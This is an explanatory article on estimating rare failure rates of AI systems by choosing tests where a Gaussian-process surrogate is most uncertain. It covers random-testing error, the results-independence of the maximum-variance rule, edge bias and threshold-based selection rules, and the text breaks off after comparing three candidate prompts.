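# Choosing tests by uncertainty to estimate rare failure rates of AI systems, and correcting the bias

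## What is a rare failure rate, and how does a Gaussian process choose the next test?

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that it gives a wrong or harmful result in a given use. For many systems and tasks that probability is small, one in a thousand or one in a million, but heavy use can still produce many failures. A chatbot that fails once in a thousand uses and answers ten million questions a day fails about ten thousand times a day. Measuring such a rate takes a lot of work because nearly every test ends in a pass, and for each test someone has to run the system on an input and judge the result, sometimes with the help of a human expert.

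When statisticians can take only a few measurements, they have long chosen them carefully instead of at random. One proposal for testing AI systems applies this idea. The tester fits a surrogate, which is a fast statistical model that predicts the outcomes of tests not yet run, and then tests the input where its predictions are most uncertain. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted mean and a variance for every input. Finding rare failures and estimating the failure rate from them are separate problems, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

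### Failure rate, operating distribution and test pool

Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 if it passes. Let p(x), the operating distribution, be how often each input x occurs in the use for which the tester wants to claim a failure rate. The failure rate r is then the average of f over that distribution:

r = Σ p(x) f(x), summed over all inputs x.

A failure rate therefore depends on both the system and how people use it. Suppose a system fails on 100 of 100,000 prompts. If users send all the prompts equally often, the failure rate is 0.1%. If they send each failing prompt ten times as often as each of the others, the rate is about 1%, even though the system has not changed.

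*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition, with one refinement, to measure how often language models get school arithmetic problems wrong. A model can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so they averaged each prompt's probability of failure instead of a fixed 0 or 1. They also defined a failure as a wrong majority vote over several runs, with ties counting as failures. Their operating distribution gives equal weight to about 100,000 variants of a problem, which differ in names and numbers. This weighting is a convention, since people don't ask the variants equally often in real life, but it is a good one as long as the reader knows that the failure rate depends on it.

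Most testers cannwrite down the operating distribution, because it depends on what people will type in the future. They instead use a test pool, a finite set of inputs that represents the operating distribution, such as a random sample of logged prompts. In a random sample of N prompts, each prompt represents an equal share of use, so p(x) = 1/N, and the failure rate over the pool is the number of failing prompts divided by N. This rate can differ from the true rate because of sampling error. If the true rate is 0.1%, a pool of 100,000 prompts will contain 100 failures, give or take about 10. The budget is the number of tests that the tester can run, which is usually far smaller than the number of inputs in the pool.

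The arithmetic throughout uses one example, in which a tester has a pool of 100,000 prompts and a budget of 1,000 tests. 100 of the prompts fail, so the true failure rate is 0.1%, but the tester doesn't know this rate or which prompts fail. For simplicity, each prompt either always fails or always passes.

### What random testing costs

The obvious approach is to test 1,000 prompts drawn at random and report the raw failure share, which is the number of failures divided by the number of tests. We can judge this or any other method by the estimates it would give if we repeated the whole test campaign many times. The method's bias is its average estimate minus the true rate. Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and its standard error is the square root of the variance. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure whose ranges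 would contain the true rate in 95% of campaigns.

Under random testing the raw failure share has no bias. Its standard error is

√( r(1 − r) / n )

for n tests. In the running example that is √(0.001 × 0.999 / 1,000), or almost exactly 0.001. The standard error is as large as the rate itself.

The tester expects one failure on average, but the actual number varies. In about 37% of campaigns there are no failures, so the raw failure share is zero. In another 37% there is exactly one, and the estimate happens to be correct. In 18% there are two, so the estimate is double the true rate, and in the remaining 8% it is at least triple. A campaign of this size can't produce an estimate of 0.05% or 0.15%, because the estimate moves in steps of 0.1%.

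When failures are rare, the standard error as a fraction of the failure rate is close to 1/√(expected number of failures), so an error of 10% takes about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that means 100,000 independent random draws, or about half the pool if the tester never repeats a prompt. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, Kim and colleagues calculate that the same relative precision takes ten million runs, and they note that the long reasoning traces of recent models make each run more expensive.

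Random tests that find no failures still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives r ≈ 3/n, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0 to about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit is 0.3%, three times the true rate in the example. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million random tests without a failure.

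### How a Gaussian process predicts untested inputs

Random testing does not use similarities between prompts. This wastes information if failures cluster, and Kim and colleagues found evidence that they often do. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures occurred when one parameter was 2/7. (In one answer, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.) In a problem about sugar and water, one parameter value accounted for 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures, and in a third problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures occurred when an area was 35. These are small models on easy problems, but a surrogate relies on this kind of pattern. If failures were scattered through the pool with no pattern, a tester could not use the result at one prompt to predict results at similar prompts, and no surrogate could help.

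A Gaussian process uses the similarity between inputs to make predictions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, define it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here, each random variable is the unknown test result at one input. Before any test, a bell curve for each input describes what result the tester expects. The curves are linked, so a test result at one input shifts and narrows the curves at similar inputs but barely changes those at dissimilar inputs.

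The strength of the link comes from a function called the kernel, k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the results at two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp( −d² / (2ℓ²) ),

where d is the distance between the two inputs and ℓ is the length-scale. The kernel is 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at a distance of one length-scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Rasmussen and Williams describe the length-scale informally as roughly the distance one has to move before the function can change significantly. With a short length-scale, a test is informative only about its close neighbours. With a long one, a few tests pin down the whole space, or at least the formulas will come out as if they did.

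Suppose the tester has run n tests. Write y for the list of results, K for the n-by-n table of kernel values between every pair of tested inputs, and k(x) for the list of kernel values between a new input x and each tested one. Let m be the mean that the tester assumed before any test, and σ² the variance of the noise in a single test result (zero if repeating a test always gives the same answer). The prediction at x is then a bell curve with

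posterior mean: μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

posterior variance: s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

where I is the identity matrix. The posterior variance is the surrogate's predictive variance.

The mean starts at the prior guess m and moves towards the results at similar inputs, in proportion to the similarity. The variance starts at the prior variance k(x, x) and falls by the amount the tests so far explain. The matrix inverse prevents double counting, because two tests of nearly the same prompt carry little more information than one. For a single noise-free test, with m = 0 and the kernel above, the formulas reduce to μ(x) = k·y and s²(x) = 1 − k², where k is the kernel value between x and the tested input.

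The results y appear only in the formula for the mean, so they don't directly affect the variance. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008) point this out in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, a study of where to put temperature sensors. For a given kernel, their map of predictive variance over a laboratory is the same whatever temperatures the sensors read. Results affect the variance only when the analyst uses them to re-estimate the length-scale and other kernel settings.

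### Prompts as points, and passes as numbers

To apply the kernel to prompts, which are text, we need a way to measure the distance d between them. The usual solution is an embedding, in which a neural network converts each prompt into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The network is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. Each list is treated as a point in space, and d is the distance between two points. A simpler option is available when prompts come from a template. Kim and colleagues, who do not use a Gaussian process, describe each prompt by the values that fill the template's blanks, such as a name, a kind of fish, and three numbers. A kernel could compare these values directly, for instance by counting the blanks in which two prompts differ.

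The choice matters because the surrogate can exploit clusters of failures only if the distance reflects them. Two juggling problems that differ only in the fraction, 2/7 in one and 3/7 in the other, would probably have almost the same general-purpose text embedding, so a Gaussian process on that embedding would predict nearly the same result for both. In a description by template values, the fraction has its own coordinate, so the kernel can use the difference.

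Test results also need adapting, because a Gaussian process predicts numbers on a continuous scale, while a test ends in a pass or a failure. There are two common ways to handle this.

If the test produces a score, the surrogate can model the score, and a threshold defines failure. For example, a grader might rate the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.8 counting as a failure. The failure boundary is then the set of inputs where the score crosses 0.8. Scores are especially useful when failures are rare, because a passing score of 0.7 still shows that the answer came close to failing.

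If only the verdict is available, the analyst puts the Gaussian process on a hidden quantity g(x) and converts it into a probability of failure with a link function. *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) uses the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−g)), whose inverse is the logit. The probit link uses the cumulative normal curve instead. With either link, the exact posterior for g is not Gaussian, so the formulas above no longer hold exactly. Williams and Barber use Laplace's approximation, which replaces the true posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. The shape of that peak depends on the verdicts, so the variance in this version does too.

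On the hidden scale, a failure probability of 0.1% corresponds to g = −6.9. If g has a standard deviation of 2, the range of two standard deviations either side runs from a failure probability of about 0.002% to about 5%. The surrogate's estimate of g is very uncertain, but a pass is by far the most likely result everywhere in that range.

### The maximum-variance rule

A selection rule is the formula that decides which input to test next; the machine-learning literature calls it an acquisition function. The maximum-variance rule always tests the input with the highest predictive variance. Gramacy (2020), in the textbook chapter *Model-based Design for GPs*, calls it the simplest sequential scheme for Gaussian processes and sets it out as a loop. Applied to a test pool, the loop is:

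1. Test a small starting set of inputs, chosen to spread over the pool.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all the results so far, including the length-scale and the other kernel settings.
3. Compute the predictive variance at every untested input in the pool.
4. Test the input where it is highest.
5. Add the result to the data and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The computing takes little effort compared with the testing, at least for budgets of this size. The number of operations needed to refit the kernel settings grows with the cube of the number of tests. For 1,000 tests, that is about a billion operations, which a modern computer can handle easily. Gramacy also gives updating formulas that reduce the computation when the settings stay fixed.

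Step 2 is harder because rare failures provide very little information for fitting the length-scale. Analysts usually fit it by maximum likelihood, choosing the value under which the observed results would have been most probable. In the running example, a starting set of 50 random prompts contains no failure in about 95% of campaigns. If the tests yield only verdicts, all 50 results are then identical and hold no information about how far a cluster of failures might extend. Gramacy warns more generally that when a design relies on a model, what the analyst thinks they know before collecting data is often wrong.

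For example, suppose the inputs are positions on a line from 0 to 1 and the length-scale is 0.3, so the kernel is exp(−d² / (2 × 0.3²)). The tester has run a single noise-free test at 0.2. At position 0.3, the distance is 0.1, the kernel value is exp(−0.01/0.18) = 0.946, and the predictive variance is 1 − 0.946² = 0.105. At position 0.8, the distance is 0.6, the kernel value is exp(−2) = 0.135, and the predictive variance is 1 − 0.135² = 0.982. The test at 0.2 has therefore removed about nine tenths of the variance at 0.3 and almost none at 0.8. The next test goes to position 1.0, where the variance is highest.

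The calculation did not use the result of the test at 0.2. Suppose that result was a failure, scored as 1 against a prior mean of 0. The posterior mean is then 0.946 at position 0.3, which strongly suggests more failures nearby, and 0.135 at position 0.8. Under the maximum-variance rule, the next test is still at 1.0.

Continuing with the same kernel gives the following predictive variances:

| Position | After a test at 0.2 | After tests at 0.2 and 1.0 | After tests at 0.2, 1.0 and 0.6 |
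|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.359 | 0.358 | 0.307 |
| 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.043 |
| 0.6 | 0.831 | 0.671 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.982 | 0.346 | 0.075 |
| 1.0 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |

The third test falls at 0.6, halfway between the first two, and the fourth at 0. On a line, then, the rule places each new test in the middle of the widest gap or at an untested end.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule belongs to a field called optimal experimental design, the study of which data to collect. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) traces the field to the agricultural trials of the early twentieth century and the work of the statistician Ronald Fisher. It identifies a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley as the closest ancestor of today's information-based criteria, which remained largely impossible to compute for decades. It also distinguishes designs that the experimenter fixes in advance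 from sequential designs, where each result can influence the next choice. The loop above has a sequential form, but with a fixed kernel and the plain regression formulas, a tester could write out the entire list of tests before running any of them, because the variance does not depend on the results.

Spatial statisticians already knew the greedy version, in which the analyst keeps adding a measurement where uncertainty is highest, before machine-learning researchers took an interest in it. Krause and colleagues call it a typical technique for placing sensors, and cite work by Shewry and Wynn from 1987 and by Cressie from 1991. The justification is based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. A Gaussian quantity with variance s² has entropy ½ log(2πe·s²), which rises with s², so the input with the highest variance is the one whose result is hardest to predict. For a fixed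 set of locations, the total entropy is the entropy at the measured locations plus the entropy that remains once the analyst knows those measurements, so measuring where entropy is high leaves less of it remaining.

Machine-learning papers usually cite MacKay (1992), *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. MacKay asked how much information a learner should expect to gain from a candidate measurement, and derived three criteria, one for each of three things the learner might want to know about. All three assume that the model can represent the true function, and MacKay warned in the abstract that this assumption might be their main weakness. Gramacy explains that MacKay was working with neural networks and argued that repeatedly measuring where the variance is highest approximates a maximum-entropy design.

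Seo, Wallat and colleagues (2000), in *Gaussian Process Regression*, applied the idea to Gaussian processes. They tried two rules for choosing where to measure next. One picks a point where the predictive variance is high, and the other picks the point that would most reduce the average variance over the inputs of interest. On a two-dimensional toy problem and a real benchmark, they found the variance to be a reasonable criterion. Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad (2026), in *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*, say that researchers in the physical sciences commonly score candidate experiments by a Gaussian process's uncertainty and run the one with the highest score.

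The name "uncertainty sampling" comes from separate work on a problem closer to that of rare failures. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) wanted to train a program to recognise news stories on a given subject, using examples that people had to label by hand. They observed that if one text in a thousand is on the subject and people can label only 500 texts, a random sample will usually contain none on the subject. They therefore used a loop much like the one above, in which the program repeatedly picks the texts it is least sure how to classify and a person labels them. On Associated Press headlines, for subjects that made up between 0.07% and 0.5% of the stories, this cut the number of labels needed for a given accuracy by a factor of up to 500.

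Two features of the experiment limit what that figure implies about finding rare failures. First, Lewis and Gale used "uncertain" to mean a predicted probability close to 0.5, which picks out texts near the border between the classes, while predictive variance picks out inputs far from earlier tests. An untested region where the surrogate's best guess is a failure probability of 0.1% can have a very high variance on the hidden scale, but Lewis and Gale's rule would choose it among the last. Second, they started every run with three known members of the class, whereas a tester looking for unknown failures may have none. They pointed out that without a reasonable initial classifier, there might be a long period of random sampling before an example turned up.

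None of these researchers set out to estimate how often something happens. MacKay, like Seo and colleagues, wanted a more accurate model, Krause and colleagues wanted a good map of temperatures, and Lewis and Gale wanted a good classifier. An unrepresentative sample does no harm for those purposes, but it biases an estimate of a failure rate. A tester who chooses inputs by any such rule therefore has to correct for the choice, for example by weighting each result according to how likely the rule was to select it.

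The maximum-variance rule won't necessarily find AI failures sooner than random testing, even if unknown failures lie mostly where tests are sparse. The case for the rule is that failures cluster, so a region where several tests have all passed is probably safe, and unknown failures must lie mostly in regions with few tests. Predictive variance is highest in those regions, so testing there should find failures sooner. But in the running example 99.9% of the pool passes, including almost all of the untested regions, so a test chosen for its high variance is still very likely to pass.

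## Does testing where the Gaussian process is most uncertain find rare failures?

The plain maximum-variance rule finds rare failures about as slowly as random testing, because test results don't affect where the next test goes. If the first ten tests in a region all fail, a human tester would test there again, but the rule still puts the next test where tests are sparsest, as it would if all ten had passed.

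### The results drop out of the formula

The proof needs two assumptions: the kernel settings stay fixed, and the noise in the results is Gaussian with a known variance σ². The first test goes to the input with the highest prior variance. (With the squared exponential kernel every input ties at 1, so the tester needs some rule for breaking ties.) Call this input x₁. After the test, the variance at any other input x is

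s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²).

The result y₁ does not appear here, so the second test goes to the same input x₂ whether the first one passed or failed. The test at x₂ then lowers the variance at x by a further

c(x, x₂)² / (s²(x₂) + σ²),

where c(x, x₂) is the covariance between the results at x and x₂ that remains after the first test. This covariance also depends only on the kernel and on x₁. The same argument applies to the third test and to every later one, which is why a tester can write out the whole list in advance.

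This happens because of a special property of Gaussian distributions. A surprising result shifts the predictions at similar inputs far more than an expected result does, but both narrow the bell curves by the same amount.

In *Dynamic Batch Bayesian Optimization*, Azimi, Jalali and Fern (2011) prove the general result that the variance after adding any number of tests at once doesn't depend on their results. This makes it easier to run several experiments in parallel, which was their goal. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) show that Bayesian linear regression has the same property, and add that the list of experiments is the same even if the model is wrong. Testers of language models can use the property too. In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note that their variance-based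 rule ignores the observed results, so they can compute batches of tests in advance.

Parallel testing is convenient but has a serious drawback for finding failures. The same pool and kernel produce the same 1,000 prompts for a chatbot that gives wrong drug doses and one that gives wrong tax advice. In the running example, a fixed list of 1,000 prompts will contain one failure on average, like a random sample, unless the failures happen to lie where the list is dense. Whether the rule beats random testing therefore depends entirely on how the list is spread.

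### The tests are evenly spaced

Predictive variance is high far from earlier tests, so the rule resembles farthest-point sampling, a simpler rule that always tests the input farthest from its nearest tested neighbour. *Practical Batch Bayesian Optimization for Less Expensive Functions* (2018) proposes replacing the variance with the distance to the nearest tested input, which takes less computation.

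Jarl and colleagues measured how closely the maximum-variance rule resembles farthest-point sampling. They first used the surface of a sphere, which has no edges, and its counterpart one dimension higher. Their target function was close to 1 inside one or two round caps and close to 0 elsewhere, with a narrow transition between, much like a harm score with one or two failure regions. After each of 100 tests, they predicted the function everywhere from the nearest tested point, and they summed the errors over all rounds. The maximum-variance rule's total error was within 1.7% of farthest-point sampling's in every setting. Two more complex rules, which choose the test that most improves predictions across the whole space, had similar totals.

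Even spacing did make the map more accurate. On the ordinary sphere with one cap, random testing accumulated 42% more error than farthest-point sampling. But this error is averaged over the whole surface, so when nearly all of the sphere passes, a map can be accurate on average even if the tester hasn't found the one small region that fails.

### The tests crowd the edges

Most input spaces do have edges. A template might allow numbers from 1 to 100, and a driving simulator might allow speeds up to a fixed limit. The rule spreads its tests less evenly in such a space.

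*Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund, 2026) explains why testing where the Gaussian process is most uncertain favours the edges and corners of the input space. Each test lowers the variance at nearby inputs. An input in the middle of the space can have tests on every side, but an input at an edge can have them only on the inner side, and at a corner of a D-dimensional cube only 1/2ᴰ of the surrounding neighbourhood lies inside the space. The variance therefore stays high at edges and highest at corners, so tests go there regardless of how the system behaves.

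In one experiment, Bånkestad and colleagues spread 5, 10 or 25 starting tests evenly over a square and recorded where the next test would go. They repeated this with 10,000 different starting sets, and the next test always fell within 0.05 of the edge, a strip that covers 19% of the square. The next test also tended to fall near the edge for every length-scale they tried in two to six dimensions, and when they fitted the kernel to data from three test functions.

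Over a whole run, the share is lower in two dimensions because each test at an edge reduces the variance near it. Jarl and colleagues found that 56–58% of the rule's tests on a square lay within 0.05 of an edge, and 84–99% of its tests in a three-dimensional cube lay that close to a face. The shares were 20% and 27% for a Sobol sequence, a standard list of evenly spread points fixed in advance. These are almost exactly the fractions of the square's area and the cube's volume that lie within that distance. The interior of the square thus received about half as many tests as even coverage would give it, and the interior of the cube received between a fifth and a seventieth as many.

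This can make the rule worse than a method that doesn't adapt. On four of the test functions, its accumulated error was 1.8 to 12.6 percentage points higher than the Sobol sequence's. On two functions, the error rose as the rule added tests.

Two methods partly correct the excess of tests near edges. Bånkestad and colleagues added mirror images of the space beyond each edge to the kernel, which removed 7% of the excess edge tests in two dimensions and 28% in six. Jarl and colleagues scaled down the variance near edges by the amount that an evenly spread design would typically leave there, which cut the accumulated error by 8–14% relative to farthest-point sampling. This correction restores even coverage, but the list of tests still does not depend on their results.

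In a pool of logged prompts, outliers such as prompts in rare languages or with garbled text are the closest equivalent to edges. If an AI system fails more often on these prompts, concentrating tests on them will help to find failures. But that would depend on the system's weaknesses happening to fall on the prompts that the kernel places far from the rest, and a tester who expected this could sample the outliers directly.

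### How many tests does it take to hit a failure region?

Suppose the edge problem is solved and the tests are perfectly spaced. Let the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and let the failures fill a smaller, aligned cube with sides of length a. The failure region's volume is v = aᵈ. In three dimensions with a = 0.1, v is 0.001.

The space divides into 1,000 cubes of that size. The failure region could be any one of them, so a tester needs a test in every cube to be certain of hitting it. Testing the centre of each cube is enough, because a cube of side 0.1 contains one of those centres wherever it lies. In general, guaranteeing a hit takes about 1/v tests.

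Under random testing, each test hits the region with probability v, so the average wait is also 1/v, or 1,000 tests here. After 1,000 random tests, the chance of having missed the region is still 37%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000 tests. If the tester works through the grid in an order unrelated to the failures, the first hit comes after about 500 tests on average, and 950 tests give a 95% chance of a hit. Perfect spacing therefore cuts the average wait in half and the number of tests needed for a 95% chance to about a third. This saving is useful, but for a failure region with a millionth of the volume, the average wait is still about 500,000 tests.

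The grid's advantage over random testing shrinks if the failures are split among separate regions. Suppose the same total volume consists of ten cubes, each with v = 0.0001 and placed independently. The 1,000-point grid hits each cube with a probability of about 10%, so it hits at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The probability for 1,000 random tests is 63%.

If the tests don't form a perfect grid, the size of failure region they are guaranteed to hit depends on the fill distance, which *Adaptive quadrature schemes for Bayesian inference via active learning* (2020) defines as the largest distance from any point in the space to its nearest test. A round failure region with a radius larger than the fill distance must contain a test. Tests that crowd the edges leave wider gaps inside, so the same guarantee takes more tests.

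### Volume is not use

The comparison so far assumed that use is spread evenly over the space, which is rarely true. Thousands of nearly identical requests for a cover letter may occupy a tiny volume, while a few hundred strange prompts are scattered over a huge one. Random tests drawn from the operating distribution hit a failure region in proportion to its share of use, p, whereas evenly spaced tests hit it in proportion to its share of volume, v. The table compares three failure regions that each account for 0.1% of use.

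| Where the failures lie | Share of volume | Average wait, random testing (1/p) | Tests for a guaranteed hit, even spacing (1/v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among unusual inputs | 1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Spread like the rest of use | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Among common, similar inputs | 0.001% | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The maximum-variance rule can find failures much sooner than random testing if they lie among unusual inputs, but it can take a hundred times longer if they lie among common ones. All three regions contribute equally to the failure rate, and nobody knows before testing where the failures are.

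A tester could correct the mismatch by choosing the test that most reduces the variance averaged over the operating distribution. Sapsis (2019), in *Output-weighted optimal sampling for Bayesian regression and rare event statistics*, analysed such a criterion for engineering problems such as extreme waves. The criterion accounts for how often each input occurs but not for the test results. In Sapsis's example, a quantity equals 0.1x₁ − 0.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ vary equally. The criterion treats the two inputs as equally important, although x₂ has five times the effect of x₁. It would even choose tests to explore an input that varied but had no effect. In a template for arithmetic problems, it would test many names for the person in the story even if only the numbers caused failures.

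### When the results do affect the variance

Krause and Guestrin, in *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*, ask when choosing measurements one by one does significantly better than choosing them all beforehand. Under the plain maximum-variance rule, both approaches choose the same measurements. They can differ if the tester drops one of the two assumptions in the proof, which can be done in several ways.

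Testers usually re-estimate the kernel's length-scale as results come in, so the results do have some influence on which test comes next. But a single length-scale applies to the whole space. If two untested prompts have the same pattern of distances to the tested ones, they have the same variance under any length-scale, even if one prompt's neighbours all failed and the other's all passed. Refitting therefore can't direct the next test towards the failures. Re-estimating the overall size of the variation does even less, because with noise-free results it multiplies every variance by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. On the sphere, Jarl and colleagues found that refitting the length-scale after every test brought no improvement.

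Refitting the kernel can also keep tests away from the region that matters. Gramacy demonstrates the rule on a function that is almost zero across a square, except for a bump and a dip in the interior. With only 12 starting tests, the fit sometimes treated the data as noise around a flat function and settled on a long length-scale. The variance was then highest at the edges, where tests came back near zero and reinforced the flat fit, so the tests almost never reached the interior. Gramacy avoided this by capping the length-scale. An AI system with rare failures also looks flat at first, so refitting the kernel carries the same risk.

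A more useful variant has a separate length-scale for each coordinate. If the test results vary with the fraction in a problem but not with the name, the fitted length-scale for the fraction becomes short, and the rule selects more distinct fractions to test. This reduces the waste that Sapsis describes, but the rule still gives no preference to fractions on which the system has failed.

A non-stationary kernel has a short length-scale in some regions and a long one in others. A deep Gaussian process, the model in *Active Learning for Deep Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2020), feeds the output of one Gaussian process into another. This has a similar effect, because it in effect stretches some parts of the input space and compresses others. The test results determine the stretching, so they also affect where the variance is high.

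The best evidence on whether this helps comes from a simpler method by Jarl and colleagues. They stretched the space wherever the predicted mean changed quickly, then applied the maximum-variance rule to the stretched space. On the ordinary sphere with one cap, the tests gathered around the cap's edge. The accumulated error after 100 tests was 31% lower than under farthest-point sampling, and the reduction was 12% on a sphere one dimension higher. On Gramacy's bump-and-dip function, stretching combined with the edge correction cut the error by 44.5% over 200 tests, against 7.4% for the edge correction alone. On a six-dimensional function, the two reductions were nearly equal, at 6.8% and 6.7%. A different stretching method, which re-estimated its parameters by maximum likelihood after every test, did worse than no stretching on 11 of 18 benchmarks.

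These gains depend on having already found the feature of interest. If the predicted mean is flat, there is nothing to stretch, and the method reduces to the ordinary rule. A small random starting set usually contains no failure, so with pass/fail verdicts the tester would use the ordinary rule until the first failure turned up, and finding that failure is the slow part. With graded scores, the stretching can begin earlier because the scores may already rise among the passes.

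**Transforming the scores.** Analysts sometimes fit the Gaussian process to the logarithm of a score and convert the predictions back. If the log score at an input has mean μ and variance s², the variance of the score itself is

(exp(s²) − 1) · exp(2μ + s²).

The variance on the original scale depends on the predicted log score μ, and so on the results. Suppose two inputs both have s² = 1, but one has a predicted log score of −1 and the other −4. The first has about 400 times the variance of the second on the original scale. A rule that picks the highest variance on the original scale will therefore favour inputs with high predicted scores, which is what a tester wants if high scores mean harm, whereas a rule that uses the variance of the log score will not. This benefit comes from the assumption, built into the logarithm, that uncertainty grows in proportion to the score. If that assumption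 is false, the rule will choose the wrong inputs to test.

**Modelling passes and failures directly.** A surrogate for pass/fail verdicts models a hidden quantity g(x) behind the verdict, so it has two variances, one for g(x) and one for the verdict. A rule that chooses tests by maximising the first behaves very differently from one that maximises the second.

The first is the latent variance, the uncertainty about g itself. Under Laplace's approximation with the logistic link, it has the usual formula, except that the noise variance σ² at each tested input becomes 1/(P̂(1 − P̂)), where P̂ is the failure probability at the most probable value of g. A test at an input where P̂ is close to 0 therefore counts as a very noisy measurement. For example, let g have a prior mean of −6.9 (a failure probability of 0.1%) and a prior variance of 4. If the test passes, the latent variance at that input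 falls only to 3.98. If it fails, the variance falls to 3.42. The results therefore affect the choice of the next test, but in the wrong direction. A failure reduces the variance around it about 36 times as much as a pass does, so maximising the latent variance steers the next test away from the failure.

The other is the outcome variance, the uncertainty about the verdict. If the surrogate's overall probability of failure at an input is P, the outcome variance is P(1 − P). It is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and falls to zero when the outcome is certain, with P at 0 or 1. An input with a 95% chance of failing has the same outcome variance, 0.0475, as one with a 5% chance, although a tester looking for failures would much prefer the first.

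Maximising the outcome variance does draw tests towards a known failure. With the numbers above, P is about 0.6% at an input far from any test. This is higher than 0.1% because P averages over all the values g might take, including the high ones. At an input that has just failed, P is about 10%, and it is also higher at similar inputs, so the next test is close by. As failures accumulate, the tests concentrate along the failure boundary, where P is near 0.5. Lewis and Gale used this rule for news stories, and it has the same weakness at the start. Before the first failure, P is small everywhere and highest far from the passes, so the rule again spreads the tests out.

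Outcome variance also combines uncertainty about the failure rate with the randomness of individual runs. If a language model answers a prompt correctly on half its runs, P(1 − P) stays at 0.25 however often the tester runs that prompt and others like it. The rule can therefore keep selecting such prompts after further runs have stopped adding information about where failures lie.

### Failures that similarity cannot predict

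Every method above relies on failures lying near other failures. If the 100 failing prompts were instead scattered through the pool so that every arrangement was equally likely, earlier results would not help locate the remaining failures, and any selection rule would find one failure per 1,000 tests on average.

A smooth kernel produces confident predictions that isolated failures don't exist, which is worse than giving no information about them. In the earlier example of inputs on a line, after tests at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the predictive variance at 0.3 was 0.043, a standard deviation of 0.21. If all three tests had passed, the surrogate would predict a result of 0 at 0.3, and an actual failure there, scored as 1, would lie almost five standard deviations away. Because the variance there is low, the rule would also test in the wider gaps first. A shorter length-scale would make the surrogate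 less confident, but each test would then give almost no information about nearby inputs.

Text embeddings make the search harder because they have so many dimensions. A region that spans a tenth of the range in each of just ten dimensions has a volume of one ten-billionth of the space, so by the 1/v argument no realistic number of evenly spaced tests could guarantee a hit. Distances between points also become nearly equal. Two random points in a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 are about 12.9 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.24. With almost any length-scale, the kernel then assigns about the same similarity to every pair of points, and the variance hardly distinguishes one untested prompt from another.

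Real embeddings are less extreme, because prompts form groups and do not fill all the dimensions. A tester can also adapt the embedding to the task. Huang and colleagues tune theirs on other AI models' past results, so that prompts on which those models tended to succeed or fail together are close to each other. This may measure similarity better, but the variance still does not depend on failures of the system under test.

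The plain rule therefore spreads the tester's 1,000 tests across prompts that differ from each other as much as possible, including too many outliers. It can reach regions that random testing would take a long time to reach, but when it finds a failure there, it does not choose the next test any closer to that failure. To concentrate tests on failures, a rule has to use the predicted mean as well as the variance, for instance by comparing both with the threshold that defines a failure.

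## Which selection rules do steer tests towards failures?

A selection rule responds to test results if it uses the surrogate's predicted mean. Suppose that each test produces a score, and that the system fails when the score exceeds a threshold t. For an untested input with predicted mean μ and standard deviation s, the surrogate's probability of failure is

P = Φ( (μ − t) / s ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A high score raises μ at similar inputs, which raises P there, and a rule that depends on μ can send the next test to the same area. Such rules differ in how they weigh closeness to the threshold against uncertainty, so they often disagree about what to test next.

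### One threshold and three candidates

In this example, the threshold t is 1, and the tester chooses between three untested prompts, A, B and C. In the table, the straddle rule picks the prompt with the highest straddle score, 1.96s − |μ − t|, and the U function rule picks the prompt with the lowest value of |μ − t| / s.

| | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | |
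| Standard deviation | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Predictive variance | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.04 | A |
| Straddle score | 0.76 | 0.39 | −0.11 | A |
| U function | 1.11 | 0.67 | 2.50 | B |
| Failure probability | 13% | 25% | 99.4% | C |

Testing C almost certainly produces a failure. That is useful if the tester has no failures yet and wants one to show the developers, but the result barely changes the surrogate, which already predicted it.

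Testing B shows which side of the threshold B and its close neighbours are on, so it makes the estimated failure boundary more precise. Because earlier tests were close to B, the standard deviation there is fairly small and the result adds little information about the rest of the pool.

A will probably pass, but almost no tests have been run near it, so either result would change the predictions over a wide area. A failure would reveal a region of failures that no earlier test had indicated. The straddle rule picks A with its multiplier of 1.96, but would pick B with any multiplier below 1.33.

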